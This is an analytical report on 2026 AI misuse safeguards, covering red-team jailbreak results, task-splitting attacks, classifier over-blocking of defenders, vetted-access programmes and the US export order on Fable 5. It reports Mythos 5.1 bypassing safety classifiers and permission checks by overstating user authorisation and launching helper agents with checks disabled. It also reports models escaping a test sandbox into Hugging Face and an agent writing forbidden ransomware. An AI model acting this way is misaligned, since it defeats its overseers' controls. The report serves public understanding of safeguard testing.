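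Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks on Fable 5 and Opus 5. Reusing tasks makes it easier to compare models but also lets Anthropic learn from the earlier attacks. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, so its result is more informative than you would expect from the number of attempts.

Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the rules, which Anthropic had changed since June. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrate them. Neither counts as a break, because Anthropic now permits both. The new rules may well be better, since defenders need this help. But the "no jailbreak found" results for the two models are not directly comparable, because testers were looking for different things each time.

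Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left UK AISI, the tester that had made the most progress in June, out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. If that is right, nobody continued the institute's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 and tried it on the new model before the public got access. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its worst category, for either model. That conclusion would be more convincing if UK AISI had had more time to look for one.

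A classifier for agents may have to withstand a capable model as well as a hostile user. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

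### Harmful projects in harmless parts

The 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported are the most informative result in the September tests. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one, in which Fable 5.1 found and patched a vulnerability, was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

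Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. In three of them, the second model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 supplied. In the fourth, on Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote and ran some of the code, and the second model wrote the component that aimed it at the target.

Anthropic plays down these results because every success needed a lot of manual work, applied to one task only, and relied on the weaker model for the critical steps. It expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. The argument turns on a difference:

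uplift = success rate with both models − success rate with the weaker model alone

If the weaker model would have succeeded anyway, there is no uplift and the classifiers let nothing important through. The weaker model plausibly would have succeeded with Log4Shell, which every scanner detects. But Anthropic states this as an expectation, and the obvious check would be to run the weaker model alone on the same tasks.

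A more serious limitation is that Trajectory Labs and Gray Swan both worked with known vulnerabilities. An attacker exploiting a documented flaw can start from public descriptions and often the published fix, neither of which exists for a new flaw. Without them, the weaker model might be unable to fill the gaps, and the attack would fail. Or Fable 5.1's contributions might make the attack possible, and the uplift could be large. We can't tell from these tests which is more likely, and the strongest models stand out at exploiting unknown flaws.

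Better classifiers can only partly stop attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. If each request could come from a textbook or a maintainer's to-do list, a classifier that blocked it would also block the maintainer. The harm comes from combining the answers, and Anthropic can look for combinations only among the conversations it stores. It has no record of what a user does with an open-weight model on their own computer. But an attacker has to understand the task well enough to split it, so the classifiers still stop novices.

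### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, had about 55 percent fewer blocks overall than its predecessor, with 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting*). The company says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.2 could block fewer requests than Fable 5.1 and still be equally hard to misuse. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.1 were mistakes and five stopped real attacks. Anthropic could cut the total to 40 and still stop all five, but it could also reach 40 by missing some of them. The figures show that Fable 5.2 interrupts its users less often, but only new attacks could show whether it is equally hard to misuse. The figures also come from three of Anthropic's own products, Claude.ai, Claude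 Code and Cowork. An attacker might prefer to connect their own software to the model, where the mix of requests is different.

The safeguards are only as good as before, but they now protect a more capable model, so each miss may do more harm. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, found 89.6 percent of them, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. That is a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

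### Rival models

Comparisons between companies are scarce because each developer tests its own models on its own tasks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models with the same attacks and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

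In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 were cheap to jailbreak, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. The tests predate Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6, and the Gemini result may not hold for later versions.

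The $14,000 is a lower bound on the price of a universal jailbreak, and a real one might cost much more. Organised criminals could still afford that sum, and they could spread it over many attacks. Anthropic's plan relies on noticing them before they obtain such a jailbreak. None of these tests measure how well that works in practice. The best evidence would be records of actual misuse, many of which developers hold themselves.

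FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, but this holds only for tasks that the weakest model can do. Somebody who jailbreaks Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only that model's abilities, which may be enough to write a convincing phishing email but not to exploit a browser. FAR.AI's prices measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but not how capable the model is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes Sol and two smaller versions as "High" capability in cybersecurity and calls their safeguards the company's most robust yet. But according to a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the same card records that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI then countered those specific attacks.

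If that account is accurate, it should lower confidence in weaker tests that find no jailbreaks. FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol only weeks after UK AISI's specialist team had broken it repeatedly. OpenAI's fixes may explain the difference, or UK AISI may be better at finding jailbreaks. FAR.AI also failed to break Fable 5, which UK AISI had only a short time to test before launch. Fable 5 may be harder to break than Sol, but the published tests don't establish that.

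OpenAI's newer models have made its safeguards more important. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level above High. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a practice network where testers can safely attack computers. Beating the range shows what a model can do, but not how often OpenAI's safeguards would let a member of the public use it that way.

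### The pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, sets out the decision as one of several voluntary steps towards rules that he wants to become law. The aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

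The announcement came three weeks after Anthropic had called Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as the previous version's. Both statements can be true, since filters that are good enough for one model can be too weak for a stronger successor. The pause is an unusual admission from a company with strong commercial reasons to present its safeguards as sufficient, so it is better evidence of their limits than another internal test would be.

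It is also unclear how anyone would know that the filters had improved enough. Fable 5.1's classifiers already catch everything in Anthropic's coverage test, and the outside teams that attacked it found no universal jailbreak. A more demanding test would use unknown vulnerabilities, give specialists months instead of days, and compare what attackers achieve with and without the new model. Outsiders would also need to see the failures that a developer doesn't publish. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent testers with access much like an employee's, who could see these failures.

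## What do the blocks cost legitimate users, and who is exempt?

Stricter filters might let Anthropic resume general releases, but nearly everyone they block will have done nothing wrong. Developers try to avoid blocking legitimate users by retraining classifiers to make fewer mistakes and by exempting people whose identity and work they have checked.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest. It stops 99 attackers and interrupts about 40,000 harmless sessions (0.04 × 999,900). Catching the hundredth attacker would hardly change that ratio, but a lower error rate would:

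| Share of harmless sessions flagged | Harmless sessions interrupted | Blocks that hit an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 40,000 | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | about 1 in 6 |

These inputs are illustrative, and the true share of malicious sessions could be higher. Even if it were ten times higher, about one block in 41 would hit an attacker at the 4 percent error rate, and the rest would hit legitimate users.

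A classifier can be worth having even when most of its blocks are wrong. At a false positive rate of 4 percent, it interrupts about 400 harmless sessions for every attacker it stops, so it is worth having if the average attack it prevents would do over 400 times as much harm as the average interruption. At 0.5 percent, the threshold falls to about 50 times. A ransomware attack on a hospital easily does that much harm. But if the attacker could get the same help from another company's model, the block prevents nothing and the interruptions bring no benefit.

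Error rates per session also look much worse than error rates per request. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a session of 40 requests has about a 4 percent chance of at least one block:

P(at least one block) = 1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.04

Programmers who leave an agent working for hours are therefore more exposed than people who ask a single question.

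### The published figures

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback to the older model. That figure includes requests the classifiers correctly stopped, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But attackers are rare, so nearly all of those sessions probably belonged to legitimate users.

Many of those users' blocked requests don't count as false positives either, because Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A penetration tester who asks for an exploit is a legitimate user, but Anthropic intends to block that request for the general public. Its false-positive figures therefore leave out much of the legitimate security work that the classifier blocks.

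Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in July, when Fable 5 returned after the US order, flagged harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. In August the company retrained its biology classifier and found in its own testing that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. The drop was so large partly because Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

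With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began allowing everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. It also compared how often its models' safeguards interrupted defensive work, using a sample of real cybersecurity sessions with two older models. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, such as those spent patching a known flaw or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable. Users of the strongest public model can therefore expect more mistaken blocks than users of the model below it.

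Fable 5.2 then cut biology blocks by another 40 percent. If Fable 5.1 stayed at the August level, biology fallbacks are now at about 9 percent of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60). This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different periods and perhaps different mixes of users.

### What blocked users lose

The blocks affect 5 percent of sessions on average, but a much larger share of security workers' sessions. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by CovertSwarm, a firm that carries out authorised attacks on its clients, says that for security work "that 5% is the job", while an office worker will barely notice the blocks.

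AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes an earlier case involving Claude Opus 4.7. The writer was studying a worm, a self-spreading program, that attacked users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. When the writer asked which files the worm searched for passwords and where it sent them, Claude Code refused and linked to an application form for vetted users. Anthropic's published categories class taking malware apart as benign, but its programme for vetted users lists malware analysis among the work it makes easier, so defenders may reasonably wonder which applies to them.

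Other developers' models have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". It measured how often its models answered advanced security requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted organisations, answered 95 percent. OpenAI wrote the test, and many of those requests would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but a professional whose job consists of such requests gets almost nothing from the public model.

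Biologists may lose even more. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. Fable 5's safeguards still block such work, and Anthropic says this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The company uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of why harmless and dangerous requests are hard to separate. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request about isolating such toxins would have blocked their work.

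According to Anthropic, waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. During that time everyone would have used an Opus model, which is also what a blocked user gets. The argument for accepting the blocks is that they leave affected users about where they were before the release, while everyone else gets the better model sooner.

This is a good argument for someone who wants a lab result explained. It is weaker for a company whose unattended software receives an error instead of a fallback, and for programmers whose work the July classifier began to interrupt. It also leaves out the attackers that defenders face. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4 percent of trials, against 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. If criminals obtain a model as strong as Mythos 5 elsewhere, a defender limited to Opus 4.8 is worse off than before,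 even though the defender's own access hasn't changed.

### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first answer to that problem, gave selected defenders a head start. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, but warned that attackers could benefit first if laboratories released such models carelessly. The programme grew from 40 or 50 members in April 2026 to about 200 by June, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) and SC Media. In June, members could move to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

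An invitation-only programme can't reach most defenders. In August Anthropic began offering some of them the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from a user who can steer the model directly. Claude Security, a product for large business customers, runs a Mythos model in the background, lists the flaws in a customer's code and suggests patches. A person has to approve each patch, and the customer can't ask the scanner for an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products in this way, and has set aside $35 million in usage credits for securing open-source software.

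In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only Opus and Sonnet models, to give approved users direct access to Mythos 5.2. The safeguards depend on the user's tier. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into the highest tier without a new review for the models they already use.

Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply to a separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, for access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. An exemption in one field doesn't carry over to the other, so a vetted penetration tester is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

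### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI offered wider access than Anthropic at the start. It announced a pilot in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and added tiers in April, when Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. Axios described the aim as making the tools widely available for defence while keeping attackers out. Since August, the programme has been part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

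In the August test, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model answered only 2 percent of the advanced requests, barely more than the public version. OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse, and removing the filters doesn't undo that training. Blue is meant for less sensitive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and the test doesn't measure how much it helps with that work. OpenAI had to train a separate model to handle the advanced requests, and it offers that model only through Red.

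The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is available only to some Red customers, who need further approval. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had used GPT-6 to find at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and build exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The software's owners have since patched the vulnerabilities.

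The two companies' tiers now look fairly similar:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and building exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
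| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals in defensive work, but not on GPT-6.2 models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 models; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

### What the companies check and monitor

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days.

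Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's internal team needs evidence of its security programme and its testers' skills, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants must also state that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network connections. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews, and a firm that has just discovered a break-in can't wait that long.

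Some requests are prohibited in every tier, including those involving extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and damage to physical equipment. Vetted users may still have permitted work blocked by mistake.

The companies also check up on approved customers. Anthropic normally stores these customers' conversations, but organisations already exempt from data retention can use the programme internally without having theirs stored. These organisations face the weakest blocks and leave the least evidence for a later investigation, and the same would be true of an intruder who took over one of their accounts.

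OpenAI uses a similar mix of identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal promises. Since September 1, it has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added more identity checks and closer monitoring of high-risk requests.

Monitoring is also a risk for defenders, because their conversations can reveal unpublished flaws and the methods they sell. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if the user had opted out of sharing data. Some feared that they would be training a competitor. Although the notice could easily be read otherwise, Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that users could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent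 abuse.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only the lower tier from either company. A volunteer who maintains a library like wolfSSL can apply for Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2 to confirm a reported flaw. Building the certificate forger would count as exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym have to give Anthropic their real identity.

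As OpenAI's models improve, individuals have fewer ways to reduce refusals. Daybreak Blue reduces them on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, it reduces them only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it doesn't reduce them at all. According to OpenAI, some individuals have Red access as an exception, but there is no way to apply for it. An independent researcher can therefore pass every available check and still get the newest model with its standard safeguards.

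Small firms can apply for Red Team Access, but the requirements favour established ones. A testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, have public information about its services, and provide recent evidence of client work.

Even an approved firm needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service it uses the model to provide to clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review what the client receives. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that hide the model from the customer, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it. OpenAI likewise limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and sends companies with products to a partner programme.

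Neither of Anthropic's programmes is much use to an organisation that can't pay for the model, and its cyber programme isn't open to free accounts. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits. These could help a hospital pay for scans but wouldn't help anyone pass the checks.

Foreign defenders face other obstacles. Under an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the technology or force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but they can count against a competent defender because of the country it works in. The US government takes part in every review for the highest tier, including reviews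 of foreign organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more foreign organisations eligible.

OpenAI has made direct arrangements with some foreign institutions. In September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes similar work with NATO's communications agency, which has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month. Both are close partners of the United States. A small security company in a country without such ties has to rely on the ordinary application.

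### Does vetting solve the dual-use problem?

Vetting supplies some of the context that a classifier lacks. One request OpenAI used to demonstrate GPT-5.6-Cyber was for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief could have typed the same request, so it helps to know that the account belongs to a security firm with a reputation to lose.

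Anthropic vets the customer, but the danger depends on the particular job. A penetration tester may have permission to attack one bank but not another. Anthropic asks internal red teams to confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, but the model doesn't receive proof of the bank's permission with every request, so it has to rely on what the user says. Mythos 5.1 does this more readily than Opus 5. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an approved user's account, reports that Claude Code wrote ransomware under an earlier version of the programme, even though the rules of that version forbade it.

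Some attackers will also get in. A rough estimate is:

dangerous accounts = (attackers who apply × share who pass) + (approved accounts × share that attackers take over)

If 20 attackers apply and a tenth are approved, two get accounts. If there are 1,000 approved accounts and attackers take over one in 1,000 each year, they gain a third. Three is a small number, but whoever controls those accounts can build exploits without a jailbreak, so the programme's security rules matter as much as its identity checks. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the codes that let software use an account, because anyone who steals one can use it until it expires.

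More vetting would lower both terms but put small firms and individuals at a disadvantage. A company with a security department can easily provide certificates and managed devices. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software need the help most, but they often can't provide them.

Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code, with no malicious customer involved. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident to teach it to stay within the systems it has permission to test. The company also urges Daybreak customers to turn on an automatic review of risky actions, and admits that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from their own misbehaviour.

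Giving defenders only the results, as Claude Security does, avoids some of these problems because the customer never steers the model. This works for a company that wants its own code repaired, but not for a penetration tester, who has to attack a running system, or a researcher who needs to demonstrate a new kind of flaw. The results can also be dangerous. Anyone can submit open-source code to a scanner, and a suggested patch for a flaw the maintainers don't yet know about shows an attacker where it is.

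## What happened when the US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, overriding the company's usual control over who may use them. The general public went without Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic and the government agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether the company had a fair chance to deal with it before the restrictions.

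### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, a week after an executive order set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and nobody had objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon told the administration that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. It isn't clear who proposed Amazon's test. A source told Politico, which Nolan cites,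 that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

According to the Anthropic source, an official phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, with no exception for Anthropic's staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

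The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order puzzled some supporters of export controls on advanced AI because it hit allies as hard as adversaries. "This was not well thought-out," said Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). He pointed out that the order even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

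Officials may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A confirmed intrusion would justify much more haste than Amazon's report alone. But the basis for the suspicion is unknown, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

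### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the government then issued the order reluctantly. He said he hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as Anthropic had dealt with the problem. He denied any link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes".

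Other officials gave similar accounts. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's reporting, describes an effort of about 24 hours to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, involving Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House cyber director Sean Cairncross. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's reaction had damaged the government's trust. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

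A source on Anthropic's side told Fortune (2026) that before the warning, the government had given no sign that it considered the export of Fable a national security threat. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had described the evidence to it only verbally, although it had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

These accounts are more compatible than their wording suggests. Fortune also reports that officials demanded a fix or a withdrawal, and they could have issued a 90-minute ultimatum after hours of talks. But the accounts conflict over when the talks began. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic. Axios' source at the company says that Amodei spoke with the administration after officials had told Anthropic that export rules were coming. Outsiders can't determine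 which version is right without records of the calls.

Amazon called on Thursday evening and the letter came on Friday at 5:21 p.m., so the persuasion could have lasted about 24 hours at most. A deadline set at 1 p.m. ran out at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter, so Anthropic had somewhat longer than 90 minutes.

Either way, Anthropic didn't have enough time to train and test a new classifier, which later took about two weeks. It could have paused access, since it switched both models off within five hours of the letter. Amodei therefore judged that this flaw didn't justify taking the model away from its users, though "refusal" may not be the right word for his decision.

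### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fable 5's classifiers should have stopped this.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all eight could reproduce it. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed nothing unique to a Mythos-class model. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

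Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had strong reasons to want this result. But anyone with the report can easily check the claim, because most of the models are sold publicly, and both Amazon and the government had the report. So Amazon's results probably gave attackers nothing new.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what the same bypass might have produced on a harder problem. Haiku 4.5 can match Fable 5 on a simple flaw, but it can't match what Fable 5 can do without safeguards. This seems to be what worried the government. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat in the same way because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than an identical hole in a weaker model's, because someone may widen it and gain access to greater capabilities.

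There was some reason to think that somebody could. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives more detail about UK AISI's partial success before the release. Citing Anthropic's documentation, it says that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. That sounds more worrying than anything Amazon is known to have found. But it was already known by June 11, so it is hard to see how it explains why officials who had raised no objection on Tuesday wanted the model withdrawn by Friday.

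Anthropic objected more broadly to the standard, saying that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak and that recalling models over narrow ones "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A scientist in Lutnick's department had just published support for the first claim. Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proved that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals. The proof doesn't show how hard a successful prompt is to find, and the purpose of Anthropic's classifiers is to make finding one hard.

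Anthropic's description of the flaw also changed. On June 12 its officials argued that Amazon's result did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30 the company was calling it "a borderline case" and had trained a new classifier to block it. This change lends some weight to the complaint that Anthropic had dismissed the flaw too quickly, though it doesn't prove that the flaw was dangerous.

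### The campaign to lift the order

Fifty-four security executives, practitioners and vendors sent an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on June 14. They asked the government to lift the order and to commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks. The signatories included Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The number of signatories soon passed 100, according to SC Media. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, but asked for a more grounded and transparent way of doing it.

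The signatories conceded that the new models are "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits". They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, can do this too, and that it is dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries are advancing.

Those two arguments conflict. Defenders lost little if they could switch to other models that are just as good. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much better, defenders lost a lot, but the public would also lose a lot if attackers got past the safeguards. The loss also depended on which model a defender had been using. Fable 5 already routed most security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which had no close substitute, so the letter's argument is much stronger for them.

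William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, didn't sign. He told Poireault that the government's reaction "suggests that the worries around jailbreaking these models are real", but that cutting off access so abruptly "creates chaos" inside Anthropic and among the critical industries that relied on the model.

Politicians abroad were more concerned about how easily Washington had switched the model off than about the jailbreak. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Both argued for what officials call sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country controls itself.

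On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood that the Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter under a rule about foreign military-intelligence users, and they asked for the facts behind its finding of such a risk. (Whether that rule can cover a hosted model at all is a separate legal question.) Several of their other questions went to the heart of the dispute:

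- Who had carried out the technical evaluations behind the order?
- Did other public models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability, and had the department tested them against the same standard?
- When had officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and had they given it the facts and a chance to fix the problem?
- What would the department need to see before it restored access, and who would decide?

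They wanted answers by June 26.

### A list of approved organisations

On June 26 Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he credited the company with "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 in two cases. The organisations listed in Annex A, which Anthropic described as a set of US organisations, could use the model, and so could their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it too. Everyone else still needed a licence, and nothing changed for Fable 5.

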